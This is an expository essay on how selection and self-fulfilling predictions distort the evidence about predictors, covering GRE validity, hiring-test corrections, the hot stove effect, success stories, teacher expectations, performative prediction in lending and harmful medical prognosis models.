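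In 2019 Casey Miller and four colleagues reported that the usual admissions criteria, including GRE scores, failed to predict who would complete a physics PhD. Weissman's reply to that study also raises a problem unrelated to missing applicants. The quantitative and physics scores overlap, with a correlation of 0.55, so their separate effects are hard to estimate in a model that includes both. Weissman compares this to predicting height from left and right shoe sizes. Neither may look significant once the other is in the model, but throwing out both would be a mistake. Weissman estimated that the two scores combined had an effect about 4.5 times its standard error. Among US students, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the combined score roughly doubled the odds of finishing, slightly more than the same move in undergraduate grades did.

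Weissman's other main objection was that the 2019 model compared students within tiers of similarly ranked programmes. A student with low scores at a highly ranked programme probably had other strengths, such as research experience, that the model did not include. Comparing that student with higher-scoring classmates would make the scores look less useful than they were.

Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020), in *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access"*, fitted a model without the tiers and got almost the same result for the physics test. The estimated effect was 0.0058 per percentile point (standard error 0.0031), compared with 0.005 (0.003) before. They took this as evidence that the tiers had not biased their findings. But the new model measured each student's score against the average for that student's own programme, so it still compared classmates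 who had all been admitted by the same committee. It therefore does little to answer Weissman's objection.

They also argued that range restriction was a minor issue for the quantitative test and not an issue for the others. This seems fair for physics scores, since the middle half of their students spanned 43 percentile points, compared with 49 for everyone who took the GRE intending to study physics. They wrote that the spread of quantitative scores in their sample was about two-thirds of the spread among those test takers, but their figures are 10 points and 22, which is less than half. They expected any correction to be modest anyway, because physicists' scores bunch near the top of the scale and well over half fall within the range they studied.

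Neither side could see how the rejected applicants would have done. The closest evidence in Weissman's paper is a 1993 study of a psychology programme that did not use GRE scores in admissions. In that programme, the scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses on statistics, assessment and research methods. These correlations are much higher than usual, but they come from a single programme and concern coursework rather than whether students finished a doctorate.

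Pooling many studies does not solve the problem, because most of them also cover only admitted students. In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, the best-known defence of the test, Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001) raised the average correlation between verbal scores and graduate grades from 0.23 to 0.34 by correcting for range restriction and unreliable grading. About a third of the final figure therefore comes from the corrections. Critics now tend to cite a newer meta-analysis, *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2024), to argue that the test predicts important outcomes only weakly.

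Many graduate programmes have dropped the GRE without waiting to find out how well it predicts success. An American Astronomical Society task force, AAS (2025), called the general and physics tests poor predictors of success in graduate school, and reported that 194 of 199 astronomy-related programmes in the US and Canada no longer required them. Once committees ignore scores, the scores of the students they admit should show more clearly what the tests can predict, as they did in Huber and colleagues' simulations. But this can be checked only if someone collects the scores, and the task force preferred programmes to simply say that they would not ask for them.

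Kim (2025) found that acceptance rates fell after PhD programmes at a public university made the GRE optional, while the demographic make-up of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students mostly did not change significantly. The lower acceptance rates suggest that these programmes became more selective, which would make the remaining admissions criteria look like weaker predictors of success among their students than they are among applicants. The findings do not directly show whether the GRE itself predicts success.

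### When the correction overshoots

Because selection can hide a test's validity, personnel psychologists spent decades correcting every low correlation upwards. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that this led the field, including themselves, to overestimate how well many hiring methods work.

They accept the formula, but *u* is hard to find because it requires the spread of scores among both applicants and the people hired, and most studies report only the spread among those hired. Researchers typically took *u* from the few studies that had both figures and applied it to the rest. In most of those few, employers had given the test to applicants, often to choose between them. But about 80% of studies test people who already have the job and got it for other reasons, such as a good interview.

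The right correction for selection depends on how the employer chose whom to hire. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test reduces the standard deviation of test scores to 60% of its original value. Hiring the top half on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test reduces it only to about 92%. Suppose a study of current employees finds a correlation of 0.25 between the test and performance. If the employer hired on the interview, the corrected correlation is about 0.27, but a correction that assumes hiring on the test gives about 0.40.

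Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they could not tell how much restriction there had been. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the new estimates with the standard ones from 1998. The validity of cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and that of unstructured interviews from 0.38 to 0.19. The validity of structured interviews, in which every candidate answers planned questions, fell only from 0.51 to 0.42, so they now rank first. Newer data account for some of these changes. The practical loss is smaller than these drops because employers usually combine methods. Average validity across all combinations of five common methods fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

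Other specialists call the new ranking flawed and misleading. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) argue that if researchers leave some methods uncorrected, a difference between two methods may reflect how much restriction affected each one and not how well each one works.

Part of the dispute is over the value of *u*. The old figure for ability tests relied on a 1983 analysis of US employment data that put *u* at 0.67. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries*, cite a later reanalysis of the same data and, after making their own adjustment, arrive at 0.86. An observed correlation of 0.25 is corrected to 0.36 if *u* is 0.67, but to 0.29 if *u* is 0.86. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, point out that corrections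 are also inflated when researchers take the spread of scores from national norms instead of from recent local applicants, the right comparison group.

Sackett and colleagues make a good case that the old corrections were too large. It is less clear that leaving them out does little harm, because a small loss of spread can come with a larger loss of correlation. Suppose a test and an interview each correlate at 0.5 with performance and with each other, and the employer hires the top half on the interview. The spread of test scores falls by only 8%, but the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Hiring on the interview indirectly selects people on both performance and test scores, but *u* measures only the narrowing of test scores.

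### The hot stove effect

People also select cases as they go along, rather than all at once like a committee that chooses a class and then sees its results. Someone who has a bad meal at a restaurant may never return, and so never finds out whether the chef was having an off night. Someone who has an unusually good meal goes back and soon learns that the food is ordinary.

A learner who underestimates an option avoids it and so keeps the mistaken estimate, whereas one who overestimates it keeps choosing it and corrects the estimate with experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do it again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They argued that repeating whatever has worked therefore creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options.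 An organisation may look timid or resistant to change when it has only been learning from its results.

In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020), the bias appears whenever a disappointing start leads a learner to collect less further evidence than a promising one would, even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. The main example is an option whose payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the average payoff is positive and once more if not. The learner then averages all the payoffs.

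The expected final average is −0.141 rather than the true value of 0, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 has a total of 2. The next ten payoffs add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 has a total of −2 and makes only one more try, so the expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common and equally extreme, but later payoffs pull the average much closer to 0 after a good start.

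The same arithmetic explains why so many learners end up too pessimistic, even though every payoff they see is genuine and they give each one equal weight. About 37% of those who start above zero finish below it, while only about 20% of those who start below zero finish above it.

Denrell proves that this does not depend on the bell curve or on the particular numbers. If the learner starts with *k* tries, sees an average of *x̄*, and then makes *n* more, the expected final average is

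true mean + *k* · Cov(*x̄*, 1/(*k* + *n*))

The covariance is negative whenever a better start leads to more tries, so the final average is too low. It is positive if people investigate further only after a bad start, which leaves them too optimistic. More variable payoffs make the bias worse. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected average in the example falls to −0.705. A second theorem establishes a bias in the same direction for learners who give more weight to recent results.

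### Why careful learners can still be mostly wrong

These learners could be called naive, because an average of three payoffs deserves less trust than an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner allows for this by starting from a reasonable expectation and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Denrell shows that when such learners face many options whose true values vary around a known average, their final beliefs, averaged over all the learners, equal that known average exactly, however they decide when to stop. This is because a learner who could foresee that further evidence would lower the estimate should already have lowered it.

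Yet with bell-shaped payoffs and values, more than half of these learners still end up believing that their option is worse than average. The beliefs balance out across learners because the optimists hold stronger views. In a simplified example, 60 learners each put their option 2 points below average and 40 put theirs 3 points above, so the errors cancel even though most learners are pessimistic. Learners who start badly collect little evidence and so stay mildly negative, while those who remain positive have seen enough to justify a more extreme view.

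The theorem compares beliefs with the average option, not with the true value of the option each learner tried. The imbalance can be small. If the options differ about as much as single payoffs do, and learners make two tries followed by ten more or one more, about 53% of Bayesian learners rate their option below average, compared with nearly 59% of the learners in the earlier example, who simply averaged their payoffs.

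### An employer and a university it rarely hires from

Denrell applies the idea to a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it runs short of them. Suppose 60% of the second university's graduates would succeed, and many employers each hire two of them. An employer who sees both succeed hires ten more, while any other employer hires one more.

At the start, 64% of the employers see at least one failure. After their third hire, these employers have seen an average success rate of 45%. The other 36% have seen a success rate of 67%. The average across all employers is about 53%, so the university has a worse reputation than its graduates deserve, though no employer was prejudiced or misremembered anything.

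If the employers pooled their personnel records and counted every hire equally, they would get the correct figure of 60%. Pooling their opinions would not work, because an employer with three hires would count as much as one with twelve. An employer who kept hiring one graduate a year would also get close to the correct figure, but it could take many years.

Prejudice can produce the same pattern, and the hiring record alone may not be enough to tell which is responsible. Denrell argues that a firm's low opinion of a university does not by itself prove bias in how its managers think. He cites evidence that the mechanism also operates outside models, from experiments on risk-taking, a study of why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and field data on risk-taking by executives.

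Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people adapt more slowly, less precisely, or with poorer memories of what happened. An employer who forgot the two bad hires would give the university another chance, but would also keep hiring from universities that really are worse. Deliberately retrying options that have disappointed has a similar drawback.

### Success stories

Sometimes other people select the cases a learner sees. Business books and magazine profiles describe companies that succeeded, and readers who look for what those companies had in common can fall into survivorship bias. If every successful founder in a book got up at five in the morning, that may have nothing to do with their success, because the founders who failed may have got up at five too.

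The writer also chooses which successes to include. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a story in which four of the five successes share a feature. Only six of all 17 successes have that feature, and it is more common among the failures than among the successes. A sample containing only successes can be informative, but the reader also needs to know how common the feature is among all successes and among everyone who tried, which a handful of chosen examples doesn't show. For example, if 30% of all successful founders had dropped out of college, compared with 20% of founders in general, dropouts would be one and a half times as likely to succeed as the average founder.

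Lifchits and colleagues tested whether people take this into account. They recruited 1,650 people online and analysed data from the 1,317 who passed their checks. One group saw five companies worth over a billion dollars, each with a founder who had graduated from college. A second group saw the same companies, each with a different founder who had dropped out. For Spotify, the first group saw Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and the second saw Daniel Ek, who did not. A third group saw no examples.

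Participants read that there were plenty of successful founders of the opposite kind, and they had to show that they understood how the examples had been chosen. They then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, knowing that both would come from a representative database of start-ups. They would win a dollar if their founder's company also reached a billion-dollar valuation.

Of the people who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who had seen no examples and 32% of those who had seen dropouts. People recognised that the examples were one-sided but relied on them anyway. The examples were also a weak version of a success story, with no narrative and no argument for why education should matter.

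A forced choice can exaggerate a change of mind, because someone who is almost undecided can switch sides after a small change in confidence. Lifchits and colleagues therefore asked people how sure they were, on a slider from 0 to 100. They then made the answers negative for everyone who had bet on the dropout, so 100 meant certainty about the graduate and −100 meant certainty about the dropout. The average was 45 after seeing graduates and −21 after seeing dropouts, a gap too large to come from a few nearly undecided people switching sides. Many participants also came up with reasons for their bets, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative. Among those who gave reasons, 85% of the people who had seen graduates explained why a graduate would do better, compared with 38% of the people who had seen dropouts.

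Confidence did not depend on having seen evidence. Among people who had seen no examples, 74% were at least fairly confident in their bets. In the same group, 66% gave an explanation for their bets, a larger share than in either group that had seen founders.

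## Predictions that bring about their own success

People can see every outcome and still be misled. A waiter finds out how every customer tips, but if he gives better service to those he expects to tip well, the tips partly reflect his service. The typhoid physician's record had the same flaw. Such predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning that they lead to actions that make them come true. A long run of accurate predictions normally counts in a predictor's favour, even when nobody can explain the accuracy, but *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that people should be slower to give credit for self-fulfilling ones.

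### The waiter's dilemma

Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter in a busy restaurant who has to decide which customers to look after. Suppose he labels 50 of his 100 customers generous, but his choices are no better than random. He gives those 50 good service and the other 50 poor service. Whatever their label, customers have a 70% chance of leaving a good tip after good service and a 30% chance after poor service. On average, 35 of the 50 customers he labeled generous leave good tips, compared with 15 of the other 50.

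The correlation between his labels and the tips is 0.4, about as high as the employer with 200 places could have reached by hiring only people who succeeded. But the labels have no validity, because the two groups would have tipped equally well if he had served them equally well.

He could find out by giving good service to half of the customers in each group. With 200 customers, he would see something like this:

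| | Good tips after good service | Good tips after poor service | All good tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled generous | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Labelled stingy | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

The correlation between labels and tips is now zero, while the correlation between service and tips is 0.4.

If his labels are worthless, this test costs him nothing, because he gets 50 good tips per 100 customers either way. It costs him money only if he is a good judge. Suppose the customers he calls generous leave a good tip 90% of the time after good service and 40% after poor service, while the others leave one 40% of the time after good service and 20% after poor service. He then gets 55 good tips per 100 customers with his usual routine, but only 47 or 48 during the test.

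The benefit of the test depends on what the waiter could do with the result. If he has time to serve only half of his customers well, learning that his labels are worthless doesn't help him until he finds a better way to choose. If he could serve everyone well with a little more effort, he would get 70 good tips instead of 50. A waiter who is short of time and confident in his judgment can therefore reasonably decline to run the test, but his confidence comes from a record that would look much the same if he had no judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth thought this conflict between earning now and learning for later was common, and doubted that being aware of it would lead people to choose learning.

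The waiter can be right about who tips well and still give good service to the wrong tables. Suppose he serves 50 customers he calls generous and 50 others. The generous customers leave good tips 80% of the time however he treats them, while good service raises the rate among the others from 30% to 60%. Giving good service only to the generous group earns him 55 good tips, while giving it only to the others would earn 70. To use his time well, he needs to know whose tips depend on the service, and he can't learn that from his record.

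### Teachers who expected a spurt

Researchers can separate a prediction from its effects by assigning predictions at random. Rosenthal and Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, describe doing this in an American elementary school in the 1960s. They told teachers that the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" had identified children who were about to show a spurt in learning. There was no such test, and the researchers had picked the names at random. About a fifth of the pupils were on the lists, and each of the 18 teachers received between one and nine names.

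The children took an IQ test beforehand and again eight months into the experiment. Those on the lists gained more on average, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in 50. The difference was greatest in the first and second grades and tended to be smaller in higher grades. Because the names were chosen at random, the predictions had no validity to begin with, and any difference beyond chance must have arisen after the teachers saw the lists.

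In 1968 the psychologist Robert Thorndike found the children's starting scores implausible, according to Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect*, and other critics pointed out that the test had norms for only a limited range of scores. Gains calculated from unreliable starting scores are also unreliable. Rosenthal and Jacobson divided the children by grade, sex, ability track and other characteristics, which left some groups empty and ruled out the full analysis. Only a fifth of the pupils were on the lists, so the striking results for the youngest grades came from a small number of children.

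*Teachers' Expectations and Pupil Performance* acknowledges that most early attempts to repeat the finding failed. The dispute has continued, and the psychologist Lee Jussim titled a chapter on it *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*. Later reviewers have generally accepted that teachers' expectations affect pupils, but found the effect small compared with how well past performance and ability predict results. Larger studies tend to report smaller effects, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

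Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Simply Psychology reports that the effect is largest when teachers receive the expectation before they get to know the child. A teacher who has taught a child for months already has better evidence than a name on a list.

Outside experiments, teachers' expectations mostly reflect how pupils have already done, so they can be both largely accurate and slightly self-fulfilling. Suppose the pupils a teacher expects to do well would finish the year 10 points ahead of the others anyway, and the teacher's expectations add another point. The teacher is nearly right to attribute the 11-point gap to differences between the pupils. The waiter makes the same inference about customers from a 40-point gap in how often the two groups tip well, but caused the whole gap. Neither can tell from their own results how much of the gap they caused.

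### Models that change the data they learn from

In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general form. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the opening example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it thinks is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

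Let *θ* stand for the numbers that specify a model, and let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the model's error on a case *z*, its performative risk is

PR(*θ*) = the average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model the developer picks. Here *θ* appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases it has to predict. The developer usually doesn't know how *D*(*θ*) depends on *θ*, and can only find out by using a model and observing the results. Developers usually respond by retraining on the latest data whenever the old model stops fitting.

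The paper's simplest example is about a biased coin, but it can also describe lending. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If forecasts had no effect, 60% of the safer group and 40% of the riskier group would repay. But the bank offers better terms to borrowers who are forecast to be more likely to repay. Every 10 percentage points that a forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers the repayment rate by 3 points.

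The bank's first model, trained on old records, forecasts repayment rates of 60% and 40%. Once the bank acts on those forecasts, 63% and 37% repay. The bank retrains the model, which now forecasts 63% and 37%, and the actual rates become 63.9% and 36.1%. After a few more rounds, the forecasts settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%, where they match the actual repayment rates.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model. In the bank's records, the forecasts are now perfectly accurate and the gap between the groups is 28.6 points. The bank's own terms account for 8.6 of those points, but the bank cannot tell them apart from the other 20 using the latest data.

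A stable model is best only for the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would produce. In the lending example, the optimal model forecasts 75% and 25%, and the true rates become 67.5% and 32.5%. Its average squared error is 0.225, compared with about 0.230 for the stable model, even though its forecasts are further from the true rates. Its error is lower because its forecasts push the two groups' true rates further from 50%, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict.

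If *μ* is the original difference from one half and *ε* is the strength of the feedback, the stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*), while the optimal one has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). Here *μ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.3. The two models are the same only when *ε* is zero. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, but the riskier borrowers do worse under the optimal model than under any of the others. Under it, 32.5% of them repay, compared with 40% if the bank had made no forecasts.

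### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always produce stable predictions. Suppose a navigation app forecasts a jam on a certain road, so drivers avoid it and the road stays clear. After retraining on that result, the app forecasts a clear road the next day, so drivers take it and cause a jam. The forecasts alternate forever because drivers respond to any confident forecast in a way that makes it false.

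Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

*εβ*/*γ* < 1

Here *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The smoothness *β* limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the error, and so change the direction in which the model is adjusted. The curvature *γ* measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, so when it is high, the model shifts less in response to new data. The condition requires the data to respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how firmly the data determine the model.

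Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the lending example this factor is 0.3. The forecast for the safer group starts 4.3 points from its final value and moves to within 1.3 points after one round and 0.4 after two. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to stability for learners that update continually as data arrive, provided that their average error per round ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

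Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when *ε* is small. The distance between them is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* is the maximum rate at which the error can change as a case changes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the worst model available when feedback is stronger, with *εβ*/*γ* between one half and 1.

In the lending example, suppose the two groups are identical, with half of each repaying when the forecast is 50%, and each 10-point rise in the forecast now raises repayment by 6 points. If the bank starts out believing the groups differ, retraining shrinks the forecast difference by 40% each round until the forecast is 50% for everyone. The average squared error is then 0.25, the highest of any model. Forecasting 100% for one group and 0% for the other would cause 80% and 20% to repay, and lower the error to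 0.20. Few people would prefer a bank that invented a difference between identical groups and then caused it, so low prediction error is a poor goal for a model that affects what it predicts.

Retraining removes the false belief in this example because the bank's terms are proportional to its forecasts, so the terms converge as the forecasts do. The waiter's service is all or nothing. Suppose he goes by whether customers wear a watch, which has nothing to do with tipping. Even if he expects only slightly better tips from people with watches, he gives them all good service, and their tips confirm his belief. A colleague who thinks watch-wearers are stingy would find just as much support for that belief. Both beliefs are stable, in that updating on the latest tips would not change either waiter's mind.

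### Retraining only on the people accepted

A lender that uses a cut-off also accepts everyone above it and rejects everyone below it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that such cut-offs can break the assumption that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data. Their main concern is that the earlier theory assumes the developer sees everyone's outcome, but a lender with selective labels sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts.

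They show how badly this can go wrong with an example in which the population does not react at all. A lender has 1,000 applicants, 900 of type −1 and 100 of type +1, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter *θ*, which ranges from 0 to some limit *B*. The model gives an applicant of type *x* a score of *θx* and a forecast chance of repayment of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θx*)), and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. When *θ* is 0, the model gives everyone a 50% chance, and the lender accepts them all. When *θ* is 3, the model gives type +1 a 95% chance and type −1 a 5% chance, and the lender rejects type −1.

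This model can't give both types a high chance of repaying. Raising *θ* improves the forecasts for 100 people and worsens them for 900, so a lender who could see every outcome would set *θ* to 0. If the lender instead starts with any value above 0, it accepts only the 100 applicants of type +1, and all of them repay. A higher *θ* always fits those data better, so the first retraining sets *θ* to *B*, and later rounds leave it there. That is as far from the right value as the permitted range allows, and *B* could be any number. In every round, the lender turns away 900 good borrowers but sees only that everyone it accepted repaid.

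The example is deliberately extreme. It uses a model too crude to represent the fact that everyone repays, so even the "right" model gives people who are certain to repay a 50% chance of repaying. It proves that retraining on accepted cases has no general guarantee, but it does not show how far off real lenders usually end up.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them within limits. Suppose the lender knows that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying lies between *l* and *u*. If nothing is known, *l* is 0 and *u* is 1. A model's expected error on that applicant changes in a straight line as the chance of repaying rises, so the highest possible error must be at *l* or *u*. They replace the unknown error with a smooth formula that always comes out slightly above the larger of the two:

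worst-case error = ℓ₀ + log(*e*^(*l*Δ) + *e*^(*u*Δ))

where ℓ₀ is the model's error if the applicant would default, and Δ is how much that error would change if the applicant would repay instead. For accepted applicants, the lender uses the real outcomes. It then retrains on everyone together.

In the example with two types, using limits of 0 and 1, this method sets *θ* to about 0.11. The forecasts are then 53% for type +1 and 47% for type −1, much closer to the right model than 95% and 5%. But type −1 scores below zero, so the lender still wrongly rejects the same 900 people, who are most of the applicants, and learns nothing about them.

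Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, if retraining with every outcome would converge, their method eventually stays within *κ*/(1 − *εβ*/*γ*) of the stable model. Here *κ* is the largest difference that one round of retraining can create between their method and retraining with every outcome. It is small when the lender rejects few people or has narrow limits for those it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the method settles on a single model.

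To narrow the limits, they assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. For example, suppose the chance can change by at most 1 percentage point for each point of credit score, and accepted applicants with a score of 60 repay 70% of the time. Rejected applicants with a score of 50 must then have between a 60% and an 80% chance of repaying. As the lender tries different models, it accepts different people, and the limits for everyone else can narrow.

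They tested this in a simulation based on American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest, with larger changes for those with better forecasts from the model. By the end, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%. The method came closer than its competitors to the stable model that a lender who saw every outcome would have reached. Retraining on accepted applicants from several recent rounds worked almost no better than using the latest round alone, because the older data also left out rejected applicants.

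The lender still has to know how quickly the chance of repaying can change from one applicant to the next. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, it can't learn this from accepted applicants under a fixed cut-off, because two populations can look identical above the cut-off and differ below it. In the simulation, assuming half the true rate of change reduced the model's distance to the target from 0.212 to 0.159, apparently because the limits became narrower while remaining mostly correct. A lender could not rely on this happening, but it could use an expert's estimate or accept some applicants at random. In one test, the lender accepted 2,000 people at random and its estimate of the rate of change was nearly double the true value, yet its prediction error rose by only 0.001.

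### An accurate prognosis that harms patients

Hospitals often learn what happened to every patient, treated or not. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can still harm patients while its predictive record improves.

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, reasoning that the side effects are more justifiable for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,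 and in the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all.

The table adds invented figures for 100 patients of each kind. The last column gives the model's AUC, a common measure of how well a model tells survivors from patients who die. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

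| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only (the model's policy) | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| No one | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Under the model's policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Survival is no better than if the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have spared half of the patients the side effects without causing any more deaths, but the model would have looked no better than before. The hospital made the waiter's second mistake. It knew which patients would do well and assumed they were the ones to treat. It could not have discovered the error from its old records, because every patient in them had received radiotherapy.

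Forecasts can seem to improve even when the treatment goes to the right people. Medical Brief describes a similar hypothetical case in which a hospital reserves intensive rehabilitation for patients with the best predicted recovery. Those with poor forecasts get fewer physiotherapy sessions and less encouragement, and some recover more slowly as a result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment makes no group worse off, and doctors start reserving it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC will stay the same or rise. Their proof covers a simple setting with two groups, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

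Whether the new policy helps or harms patients depends on the old one. If the hospital used to treat everyone, patients with poor forecasts have lost a treatment that might have helped them, but if it used to treat no one, patients with good forecasts have gained one. The AUC can rise by the same amount in either case. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful policies of this kind appeared without unusually large treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

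Another common check is calibration, or how closely the forecasts match the actual rates. At first, this would have caught the problem in the table, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving and only 20% did. But a hospital that blamed the mismatch on an outdated model might retrain it. The new model would forecast 60% and 20%, lead to the same treatment decisions and be perfectly calibrated from then on. It would be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, and its accurate forecasts would include the 20 extra deaths.

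Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it did not change outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as they had before, or they changed treatment only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. A model that helps patients should therefore normally become miscalibrated once doctors use it.

None of this shows how often real models cause such harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' closest example from practice is small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores partly to spare patients with poor forecasts the burden of treatment that seems futile. They don't show that this has harmed anyone, but they argue that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, and that tracking performance would not reliably reveal the harm if it occurred.

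They recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares outcomes for all patients, including those the doctors decide not to treat. This would show whether using the model helps patients overall. To learn which patients benefit from radiotherapy, doctors would also need to compare treated and untreated patients with the same forecast, much as the waiter would have to serve customers with the same label differently.

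## Treatment that hides mistaken judgments

Treatment can make predictions come true, as the waiter's good service did, but it can also hide mistakes already made. A company that trains its recruits well may never discover that it chose them badly. A hospital that gives its highest-risk patients excellent care may conclude that they were never in much danger. People also credit treatment for improvements that would have happened without it.

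### Training that rescues bad choices

Without training, the employer who filled 200 places at random would see 120 of the new hires succeed and 80 fail. If that employer runs a training programme that rescues half of those who would have failed, another 40 succeed, for a total of 160, or 80%. The employer with some skill, who offers no training, gets 150 successes, or 75%. Anyone who compared the two records would conclude that the employer who hired at random was the better judge of people.

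If both employers offered the training, the skilled one would get 175 successes, or 87.5%, compared with 80% for the random one. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 7.5 because a badly chosen group has more failures for training to prevent. A programme that prevented nine out of ten failures would shrink the gap to 1.5 points. Better training therefore makes poor selection less harmful but harder to notice. If the random employer later scrapped the training, its failure rate would double from 20% to 40%, and the employer might well blame that year's applicants.

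To separate selection from training, the employer would need all four success rates in one half of this table:

| | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Random employer, accepted applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Random employer, rejected applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Skilled employer, accepted applicants | 87.5% | 75% |
| Skilled employer, rejected applicants | 78% | 56% |

Comparing accepted and rejected applicants who had the same training shows how well an employer chooses, while comparing the two columns shows the effect of the training. Employers who train everyone they hire see only the success rate of accepted applicants with training. Finding out how the rejected applicants did can mislead employers further. If the applicants rejected by the employer who hires at random took similar jobs elsewhere without training, 60% of them succeeded, compared with 80% of that employer's own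 staff. Training produced the entire 20-point gap, but the employer could mistake it for evidence of good judgment.

People can make the same mistake about selective schools. A school's graduates may do better than the applicants it rejected, but the graduates also benefited from its teaching and from having its name on their CVs. The mentoring that Hogarth and colleagues describe can mislead even a manager who compares only the people hired, if the recruits who interviewed best get the best mentors. Research grants pay for staff and equipment, so funded scientists would probably produce more than unfunded ones even if the reviewers had picked proposals by lottery.

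A regression discontinuity design estimates a treatment's effect by comparing people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Suppose a funder supports every proposal that scores at least 70. Of the funded applicants, 75% go on to publish an influential paper, compared with 40% of the unfunded. Among applicants who scored 70 or 71 the figure is 60%, and among those who scored 68 or 69 it is 45%. Applicants this close to the line are nearly alike, so the grant seems to raise their chance of publishing such a paper by about 15 percentage points. If it helps everyone equally, the other 20 points of the 35-point gap reflect the reviewers' judgment. That is a strong assumption, since the method measures the grant's effect only near the line, and the strongest applicants might have found money elsewhere. Health researchers have explored such designs for statin prescribing and for follow-up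 care after patients leave hospital, according to *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025).

A more direct test is to train some rejected applicants too, as a medical school did when it had to admit students it had first turned down. Organisations rarely choose to do this because it means giving scarce places to people they consider unsuitable, and they have little reason to think anything is wrong when their success rate is 80%.

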